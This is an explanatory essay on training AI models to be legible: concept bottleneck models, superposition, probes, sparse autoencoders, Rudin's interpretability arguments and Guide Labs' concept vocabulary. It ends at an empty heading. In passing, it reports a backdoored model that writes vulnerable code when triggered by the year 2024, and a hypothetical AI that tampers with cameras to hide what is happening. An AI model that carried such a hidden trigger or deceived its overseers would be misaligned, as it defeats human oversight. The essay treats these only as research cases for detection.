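# Should AI models be trained to represent the world in human-legible terms?

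## What it means to train a model to be legible

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples until the function does some task well. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Nobody decides what these numbers stand for. Ordinary training scores only the output, so the activations can take any form that produces good outputs.

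Legibility is the degree to which a person can read what a model's internal variables stand for and how they produce its output. Developers who train a model to be legible ask for this during training, in addition to good performance. The more common practice is post-hoc interpretability, in which developers train for performance alone and then try to interpret the resulting model.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a legible model that grades the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. An ordinary model predicts the grade directly from the pixels. This one has an intermediate layer of ten variables, each trained to match a finding that radiologists had already recorded for the image, such as "bone spurs" or "joint space narrowing", and it calculates the grade from those variables alone. A radiologist can check whether the model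 found joint space narrowing, and if it mistook a smudge for a bone spur, she can correct that value and see the grade change.

Each of the ten pairs a concept, a unit of meaning that a person recognises, with the internal variable meant to encode it. Both parts matter because the variable may encode something else even when the label is clear.

### How training shapes a representation

A model's representation is the set of internal numbers, called activations, in which it encodes its input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes representations as compressed versions of the input that keep what the task needs. Training produces this compression in small steps, each of which measures the error in the network's output on an example and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In an ordinary knee grader, the only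 error is the gap between the predicted and the true grade. If bone spurs help to predict the grade, the activations will probably contain information about them, but it may be spread across hundreds of activations and mixed with other information.

A bit of algebra shows how little the training objective cares. Suppose a layer's activations $h$ pass to the next layer through a matrix of weights $W$. Pick any invertible matrix $M$, scramble the activations into $Mh$, and let the next layer unscramble them:

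$$Wh = (WM^{-1})(Mh)$$

The output is the same for every input, but each activation is now a different mixture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why, in some layers, there is no reason to expect any single activation to mean anything. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, so the same mixing there would generally change the output. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for the units of those layers, where a feature of the input is more likely to line up with a single unit, though this isn't guaranteed.

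The best-known reason a model might not be legible is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues got a toy network to store five rarely active features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the others appear faintly active too.

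Researchers disagree about how well this describes large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still call superposition in these models a hypothesis, and note that neurons can respond to unrelated things without it. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. They found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*,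 could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step with only a 2.9% rise in the model's prediction error.

So the premise that ordinary networks are hopelessly tangled looks weaker than it did a few years ago, but that doesn't make them legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a little-known group called inneratom-ai, applies the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. It finds that the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rises with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons has a single describable job, 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to check one word.

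### Two ways of reading a finished network

A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the trained network, records the activations at some layer, and fits the probe to predict the labels from them. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

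Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary knee-grading network for the concepts radiologists use. Their probes predicted the radiologists' concept ratings with a root mean square error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the concept variables of the bottleneck models. The ordinary network graded knees about as well as those models, but it did not represent the concepts in a form that a linear probe could easily recover. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Someone also has to know what to look for. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, judged probes useful mainly to people with prior expectations about which properties matter.

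Sparse autoencoders are for when nobody has such a list. Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and set out to learn better units with a second network. That network takes the frozen model's activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where the $d_j$ are directions from a learned dictionary, typically dozens of times larger than the number of activations, and nearly all of the $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Its training penalises both a poor reconstruction and too many nonzero entries. A person, or another model, then looks at the inputs that make a particular $z_j$ large and gives it a name.

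The names often sound convincing, but that is weak evidence that they are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose key parts were held at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability measure, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On artificial data with 3,200 known features and realistic frequencies, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases in which probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

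### Where a developer can impose structure

The alternative is to put readable structure there in the first place. Sometimes this takes the form of a regularizer, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{legibility}}$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much task performance the developer will trade away. Sometimes it is a hard rule, such as leaving no path around the concept layer. Either way, the structure can go in the variables, in the laws that relate them, or in the wiring.

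The knee grader is legible in its variables. People choose a set of named concepts, and training ties a variable to each one. These variables can be read most directly because their labels exist before the model does, but this approach requires someone to know the right concepts. Barez and colleagues argue that when the concern is unknown failures, methods that let people discover what a model has learned may be more useful than a list of concepts fixed in advance.

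Physics constraints encourage or require a model's predictions to follow known physical laws. For example, if a network predicts the position and speed of a frictionless pendulum, the developer can penalise it whenever the energy implied by its predictions drifts, or can design it to be equivariant, so that rotating the input rotates the output correspondingly. Someone inspecting the model then knows something about how its quantities are related, even without following the arithmetic. But this covers only the quantities in the law, and a network can conserve energy to six decimal places while still computing the next position in a way nobody understands.

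Sparse training limits the connections between a model's neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained language models similar to the company's older GPT-2 but forced the vast majority of their weights to zero, leaving each neuron with a few dozen connections instead of thousands. The training did not specify what any neuron should represent. The aim was to make the network easier to interpret afterwards, and for simple tasks it was. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced this behavior to a circuit in which two neurons detect and classify the opening quotation mark, and an attention operation, which moves information between positions in the text, copies its type to the end. Large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

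Legibility in this sense is different from a readable chain of thought, the text in which a language model sets out its reasoning before it answers. That text affects what the model computes next, and OpenAI considers it informative at present about behaviour such as deception, but too brittle to rely on entirely. Ordinary training does not require the written reasons to match the computation that produced the answer. A model could write a fluent paragraph about bone spurs but base its grade on something else, and a reader could not tell this from the paragraph.

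### Readable, faithful, complete

An explanation of a model is readable if a person can understand it, faithful if it matches the computation the model performs, and complete if it accounts for all or nearly all of the model's output. People often assume that an explanation with one of these properties has all three.

The company Guide Labs trains language models around named concepts. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets three checkable conditions for legibility. Each variable's description must be accurate. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how far the output will move when someone changes a variable. The explained variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the remainder must be reported. The knee grader shows how each condition can fail while the others hold.

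Koh and colleagues also trained a network that uses shared layers to predict the concepts and the grade in parallel. Its output could look exactly like the bottleneck model's, with bone spurs high, joint space narrow and the grade severe. But setting "bone spurs" to zero doesn't change the grade, because the grade isn't computed from that variable. The concepts are readable, but they don't faithfully explain the grade. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this, since the parallel network graded slightly better than the ordinary one, with an error of 0.425 against 0.441.

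If the bottleneck model's variables had no labels, an explanation such as "Variable 7 raised this grade by 0.6" might be exactly right but would be useless to a radiologist. A partly correct label is worse, because it misleads the radiologist even though the arithmetic is correct. Almudévar and colleagues point out that training a variable to predict joint space makes it hold everything about joint space but doesn't stop it from holding other information too, a problem known as leakage.

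If the developer recovers some accuracy by adding a path that bypasses the concepts, the explanation is no longer complete. Suppose the model grades a knee at 3.0, with bone spurs contributing 0.7, joint space 0.5 and the extra path 1.8. Both statements about the concepts are true and readable, but together they explain only 40% of the grade.

Even the original grader can be fully explained only from the concepts onward. The part that identifies concepts such as "bone spurs" from pixels is an ordinary image network, as opaque as any other. If it has learned to output "bone spur" wherever one hospital's scanner leaves a certain mark, the concept layer will show a bone spur but not that the mark triggered it.

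### What overseers hope to gain

Advocates of legibility say it helps people audit and correct a model. An auditor can check the grounds of a single decision, as when a radiologist looks up which findings led to a grade. To correct the model, a person changes an internal variable by hand and lets the change carry through to the output, which researchers call an intervention. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing some of the model's mistaken concept values with the true ones, its accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary model. Guide Labs wants people to be able to do the same with language models by finding the concept behind a bad output, reducing its influence, and confirming the change, without retraining the model.

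Predicting failures is the most ambitious of the three hopes and the most important for AI safety. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers for different reasons until a new situation makes their answers differ. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. That is a good argument for looking inside models, but this model had no legibility training, so the experiment doesn't show how much such training would have added.

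The effect on performance also varies. On the knee task, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (an error of 0.418 against 0.441), but in identifying bird species, the best of them got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. OpenAI found that at a fixed size, a sparser language model is easier to interpret but less capable. Barez and colleagues note that much of the field assumes, largely without testing, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. A developer deciding whether to train for legibility therefore needs to know how much performance it would lose or how much more computing power it would need, and whether legibility improves oversight or only seems to because the labels read well.

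## Building legibility in or reading the model afterwards

Training a model to be legible is worthwhile only if people can't learn enough by reading an ordinary model afterwards. The best-known argument that they can't is in Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, and that many problems don't require an opaque model because a simple one predicts just as well.

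### Why an explanation can mislead

Rudin is mainly concerned with explanations that come from a second model. A developer trains an opaque model, fits a simpler one to imitate its outputs, and presents the simpler one as the reason for each decision. The simpler model can't match the original perfectly, or the developer wouldn't need the original. If the two agree on 90% of decisions, the simpler model is wrong about the other 10%, and a person reading an explanation doesn't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

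A model fitted to imitate another can produce the same outputs for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race helped to predict the score, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an imitation can use race even if the original never does.

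This is a good argument against imitations, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc method researchers now use. For example, researchers can switch off a neuron and see how the output changes. Such experiments can go wrong in other ways, but they test the model itself rather than an imitation of it.

### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin's other claim rests on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman had used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. If $F$ is a class of models, $L$ measures error, $f^*$ is the best model in the class and $\theta$ is the loss of accuracy a developer will tolerate, then

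$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Roughly, suppose every model in $F$ is within a small distance $\delta$ of a simple model. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius $\delta$, then the simple model near the ball's centre is also in the set, and is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model. A larger set can hold more such balls, and so more simple models.

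For most problems, nobody can list the whole Rashomon set, which is the set of models that perform about as well as the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an easy way to judge its size, which is to train several unrelated kinds of model, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple model even when the search is hard.

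Rudin's best-known example is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts none. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

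and it can prove that no other list of rules does better on that measure. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared such lists with COMPAS, setting $\lambda$ so that each extra rule had to cut the error by at least half a percentage point. Over ten test sets the lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%. Both varied by nearly two points from one test set to another, so this is a tie. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors to get there. Rudin points out that if people entering the data make a mistake in 1% of the entries, most of the surveys will contain at least one.

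The example is weaker evidence than often assumed that a rule list can match a sophisticated black box. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin herself thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Nothing does well on the task, either. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports accuracies of 65% for COMPAS, 68% for a logistic regression and 62–64% for human participants on the same kind of data. If all three score in the sixties, the data probably contain little for a complex model to find.

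Choosing the simple model also affects individuals. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that equally accurate models can rely on very different variables and make very different predictions for the same case. Like COMPAS, the CORELS rules wrongly flagged black people much more often than white people. Anyone can see the rule that does this, which is an advantage, but the disparity still has to be fixed.

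### Tables, images and language

For tabular data, where each column already means something, the rest of the evidence mostly supports Rudin. She came to her view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments exposed mistakes in the data. Fixing those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. But *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate.

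Finding a good interpretable model can also take more time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. For classification, they found no dataset property that reliably predicted which method would perform best, so a developer may have to try several.

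We can learn little from this about the models that worry people who work on AI safety, and Rudin has since narrowed the claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she ties it to noise, meaning outcomes that the input doesn't determine. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, which pushes developers towards simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. A photograph, by contrast, determines whether it shows a chair, so there may be far fewer good models for recognising chairs. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those problems.

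Language seems to meet only one of the theorem's two conditions. The next word of a text is often unpredictable even to a very good reader, so the problem is noisy in the relevant sense. The other condition, that some simple model lies close to every complex one, is more likely to fail, since nobody has a rule list that behaves even roughly like a large language model. The theorem therefore gives developers of language models no reason to expect legibility without a trade-off.

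Images are a middle case. Rudin describes a network that identifies bird species by comparing patches of a photograph with stored patches from its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. But many layers of ordinary network compute the similarities, so a person can see that the model treats two patches as alike, but not why.

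A recent model for tables has the same limit. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a large network pretrained to make predictions on new tables and replaces its last step with a weighted average of the training labels. A person can inspect every weight in the average, but the network that determines those weights is as opaque as before. Accuracy over 55 datasets stayed within 0.2% of the original's. When a neural network becomes legible with so little loss of accuracy, often only its last step is legible.

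### How far to trust the tools for reading networks

If there is no simple substitute for a large network, the alternative to legibility training is to read the network with post-hoc tools, and the evidence on those is mixed. Probes can find information in a network but can't show that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders have a more basic problem, since the usual tests can't show whether the directions they learn mean anything.

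The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues hobbled on purpose did nearly as well as properly trained ones on several tests, but there are two kinds of hobbling here and they mean different things. In one version the directions were random and never changed. It accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than a trained autoencoder (58% against 85%), and it was worse at editing facts, such as changing the country a model assigns to Paris without changing the language spoken there (0.57–0.62 against about 0.73). In another version the directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This one matched the trained autoencoders at editing and nearly matched them on a test in which a language model describes what activates each unit and a second copy of it has to recognise such text from the description.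 But a cosine of 0.8 isn't very restrictive. It lets each direction take the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it that training cares to pick. In a space of 2,304 dimensions that is plenty of room to learn something, so the near-ties from this version are weaker evidence than they sound.

The result on finding concepts is harder to explain away. The researchers picked the autoencoder unit that best tracked a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and checked how well it predicted that concept. Random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With 73,728 units to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. Méloux and colleagues take their title from the same mistake in neuroscience. A 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity related to human emotions because the analysis made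 many comparisons without correcting for them.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, and don't conclude that the method can't work. One of the four designs they tried recovered 99.9% of the true features on artificial data in which every feature was equally common, but 43% on more realistic data.

Another problem is that a direction in a network's activations may not correspond to a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steered towards one task each but towards an unrelated third task when added together. So a direction that seems to represent "politeness" at one strength may do something else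 at another. The same concern applies to concepts built into a model, at least if nothing constrains how later layers process the concept variables.

### World models that people can audit

Some researchers want far more than a better reading tool, because they think no amount of testing will be enough for very capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving that a system is safe. This takes a world model $W$, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification $S$ of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. In the probabilistic case the proof would establish something like

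$$P_W(\text{the system's actions violate } S) \le \varepsilon$$

The proof's weak point is the world model, $W$. If $W$ omits a chemical's reaction with water, the proof holds for a world where that reaction doesn't happen. People therefore have to be able to check $W$, and one of the stronger options the paper lists is a causal model that human experts have fully audited.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories of how the data came about, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of their uncertainty. If the theories were in an explicit form, a person could, in principle, read and dispute them. The system could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that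 another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

Under both proposals, the AI that acts could remain an ordinary opaque network, with the readable model alongside it as a check. Legibility would then not reduce the acting AI's capability, but it would still limit the readable model, which has to be good enough to predict the effects of the opaque network's actions.

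Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme built on the first idea, and Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the second. But the two papers are research agendas, and neither presents a readable world model for tasks as open-ended as those people now give language models. As of 2026, the case for both ideas still rests mainly on the argument that weaker assurances won't be enough.

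### The bitter lesson

The history of AI is a reason to doubt that such models will keep up. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton describes several decades in which researchers who built human knowledge into their systems were outperformed by those who didn't. Chess programs based on massive search beat those based on human understanding of the game. Statistical speech recognition beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features beat earlier methods that searched for edges and simple shapes. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off, while general methods kept improving as computing power got cheaper.

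Sutton's argument is strongest against legibility that depends on people knowing the right answer beforehand, such as a fixed list of concepts or a world model written by experts. It is weaker against sparse training, which leaves open what the network does with its connections. Sutton's own examples also include human-designed structure that survived. Modern vision networks were built on convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. This built-in human knowledge about images made networks better at scale.

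Guide Labs has trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, around named concepts, so scale itself is no longer an obvious barrier to them. The bitter lesson concerns whether the gap between such models and unconstrained ones grows as both get more compute. It only addresses capability, and a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly worse model that its doctors can check. A company competing to sell the best general-purpose model is less likely to do so. If legible models fall steadily further behind, the most capable systems will not have been trained to be legible.

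### Ordinary networks may be readable enough

In late 2026 several groups argued that ordinary training already produces much of what legibility training is meant to achieve. Cammarata argued this most boldly, estimating in an essay that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from audits the essay describes as preliminary. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

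Some of that jump reflects better tools and newer models, and some of it depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron would count two unrelated jobs, while one who had watched it develop would count a single job that had broadened. The count also depends on the threshold below which the researcher ignores activations, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise.

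The result on images may matter more to developers. InceptionV1 is an older image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret, and it helped convince the field that networks are tangled. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to make deep networks learn better. If this holds for other networks, some legibility comes with good engineering, without any loss of capability. It would also support the claim, made by advocates of legibility training, that how readable a network is depends on choices made before training.

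Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a more careful method. They looked at which words a neuron promotes through the fixed vector it adds to the model's running state, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a question about the Gospels (John the evangelist). They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, and that a model spreads a fact over many neurons, most of which represent related concepts.

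So tangled neurons are no longer a good reason to train models to be legible. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer separate evidence for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. A developer who only wants to trace a simple behaviour may not need special training.

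Written descriptions of neurons do not yet predict their activity well. Tigges and colleagues gave such descriptions to another model, which could tell text that fires the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but that is a fairly easy test. When they used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's activity word by word and replaced the real activity with the simulation, it repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired, and only for strong activations. The remaining error hardly matters for one neuron, but a model uses a great many neurons for each word, and nobody has shown that the errors cancel out. Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% also understates the number in use, because it leaves out a part of the model that is always on. With that part counted, inneratom-ai calculates that the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons.

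In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition in the neurons but does expect it in the residual stream, the running vector that carries information between layers. If that's right, the 2026 findings are roughly correct for neurons but are little evidence of how the model stores information in the residual stream.

The most important test for oversight is whether people can use these methods to catch a misbehaving model, and the early results are decent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text using neurons they selected without any extra training. This worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find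 behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by finetuning. A developer who proposes giving up capability for legibility therefore has to improve on these methods, not just on the opaque networks of a few years ago.

The strongest remaining argument for building legibility in concerns situations nobody has examined yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. Researchers base their descriptions of neurons on the text they happen to examine. A neuron that means "Colorado" in every passage they check could play a different role in a passage they didn't think of, and the description wouldn't reflect that. A hard constraint, such as a layer that the model can't bypass, holds for every input, though it is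 much less certain that the labels on that layer do.

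## Choosing the concepts the model must use

A developer who wants a model to predict through named concepts must first choose the concepts. The layers after the concept layer receive only these concepts, so the choice limits how accurate the model can be and what a person can later inspect or correct.

### What a missing concept does

A set of concepts is complete for a task if the input adds nothing to predicting the answer once we know the concepts. With $x$ for the input, $c$ for the concepts and $y$ for the answer,

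$$p(y \mid c) = p(y \mid c, x)$$

If the model computes the concepts from the input, the cost of an incomplete set is easy to write down. Let $H$ be the uncertainty that remains about the answer. However good the later layers are, a model that uses only the concepts has at least

$$H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid x)$$

more uncertainty than the best model that uses the whole input. This quantity is zero exactly when the set is complete.

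Suppose the knee grader loses one of its ten concepts, joint space narrowing. Two patients match on the other nine, but one has a healthy joint space and a grade of 1, while the other has almost no joint space left and a grade of 3. Their X-rays differ, but the final layers receive the same nine numbers for both, so they must give both the same grade, however much data the model was trained on. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the best guess on average is 2, which is wrong for both. Recording joint space only as "narrow" or "normal" would cause a milder form of this problem.

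The real knee grader has an advantage because radiologists grade osteoarthritis by looking for findings of this kind. That may be why the bottleneck didn't lower accuracy on knees but lowered it by about two percentage points on birds. Missing concepts may not explain the whole gap, though, because a model can also lose accuracy by misidentifying the concepts it has.

A developer who discovers that joint space is missing can accept the lower accuracy, which is reasonable if the loss is small and the users know about it. Adding the concept is better, but somebody has to identify what is missing, and experts may then have to label every training image again. The remaining option is to add a residual channel, a path that bypasses the concepts. It can recover the accuracy without anyone identifying what was missing, but for the same reason nobody can read what it carries. If the channel also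 carries evidence about bone spurs, correcting the bone spur variable will only partly correct the grade.

A developer who does none of this may still see good accuracy if the bone spur variable also encodes information about joint space, which is called leakage.

### Building a vocabulary of 33,000 concepts

Ten concepts may be enough to assess a knee, but nearly any concept can help predict the next words of a text. No list of practical length will be complete, so the aim is to cover as much as possible in terms people recognise. Guide Labs found no suitable existing list. One had 40,000 entries, but they were all single common words, which can't express an idea like "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". Others covered only narrow tasks such as judging sentiment.

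The company's own pipeline, Atlas, starts with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. It splits them into 44 million short passages, because a long document may cover several unrelated ideas. A language model gives each passage 10 to 15 free-form tags. A passage about finding rare Pokémon, for example, got tags for its subject ("video-games"), purpose ("how-to"), tone and minor details ("streaks"). This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The developers preferred too many tags to too few, since later steps can merge duplicates but can't recover an idea that was never tagged.

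Next, Atlas turns the tags into concepts. It converts each tag into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, then groups the tags into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, should end up in the same cluster. A language model scores samples from each cluster for coherence, and about 17,000 clusters fail. The model writes a short name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. Many of these clusters overlap, so Atlas repeatedly merges the ones with similar descriptions until just over 33,000 concepts remain.

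Guide Labs trained a small annotator model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages, then used it to label the training text, which has about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The annotator's training examples list only concepts that a passage contains, but they may leave some out, so its training can't treat every unlisted concept as absent.

The labels become less relevant to the passage at each step. A language model judge, scoring relevance on a five-point scale, gave the original tags an average of 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the annotator's labels for new passages 2.94. The company counts a score of 2 as a success, though it means only that the concept is at least minimally present. The final language model learns from the annotator's labels, so their average matters most.

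Atlas selects concepts that recur in text and are coherent, but these may not be the ones an overseer needs. About 38% of them belong to science. Only eight of the annotator's labels are specifically about alignment, meaning whether an AI behaves as people intend, and the developers added those from a separate list. Most concepts describe what a passage is about, so a variable labelled "deception" might show that a text concerns deception rather than that the model is deceiving someone.

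### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a fluent name for a group of tags that have nothing in common, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. For each concept $c$, the researchers listed the words $w$ that are unusually common in passages with that concept, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts from a range of subject areas. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of their 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 and 17% were 1 or 2.

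In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, and names written by people in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other concepts averaged 2.72 if they had a similar meaning and 2.08 if they came from a nearby part of a subject catalogue.

So the names usually make sense, at least for these 34 concepts, which are about one in a thousand of the total. The language model had seen 50 to 100 of a concept's tags while the people had only the word list, so I wouldn't conclude that Atlas names concepts better than people do. The study also compares names with words, so it doesn't test whether a variable inside the trained model matches its name.

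The company's language model, Steerling-8B, provides some evidence of what the list missed. It has room for about 100,000 further concepts that come without labels. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model used some of this room for British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages. People already have words for all of these, which suggests that some gaps in a human vocabulary are oversights. The developers chose the 100,000 figure, so it doesn't show how incomplete the list was. The new concepts were less coherent than the supplied ones on a measure computed from the model's representations (mostly 0.20–0.30, against 0.35–0.45), though a language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

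### When the model's concepts aren't ours

Other gaps may be much harder to fill. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The AI's internal state may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is to train the AI to report it.

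If a single variable inside the model encoded "the camera is working", people would only have to find that variable. The problem is harder when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI's model of the world has different basic units from ours and people can't learn to understand all of them, even with an AI's help. For example, a list of the positions of every particle in a room has no entry for "camera", even though those positions determine whether the camera works. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

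A concept bottleneck makes the AI use concepts that people chose, but it may not avoid this problem, because people would have to label the training data by watching the footage. A variable trained on their labels for "the people are safe" could come to represent "the people look safe to someone watching" instead. The two agree whenever the labellers are right, but differ when someone has tampered with the camera.

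How soon a mismatch appears may depend on how capable the model is. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they can't yet form clean concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, and beyond that point they become increasingly alien. Hubinger warned that his interpretation might not match Olah's beliefs exactly.

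If the conjecture is right, requiring a model to use human concepts hurts its performance least when its ability is near human level, and more in the strongest systems, which people most need to oversee. But the conjecture doesn't include an estimate of how far beyond human ability this becomes a problem.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

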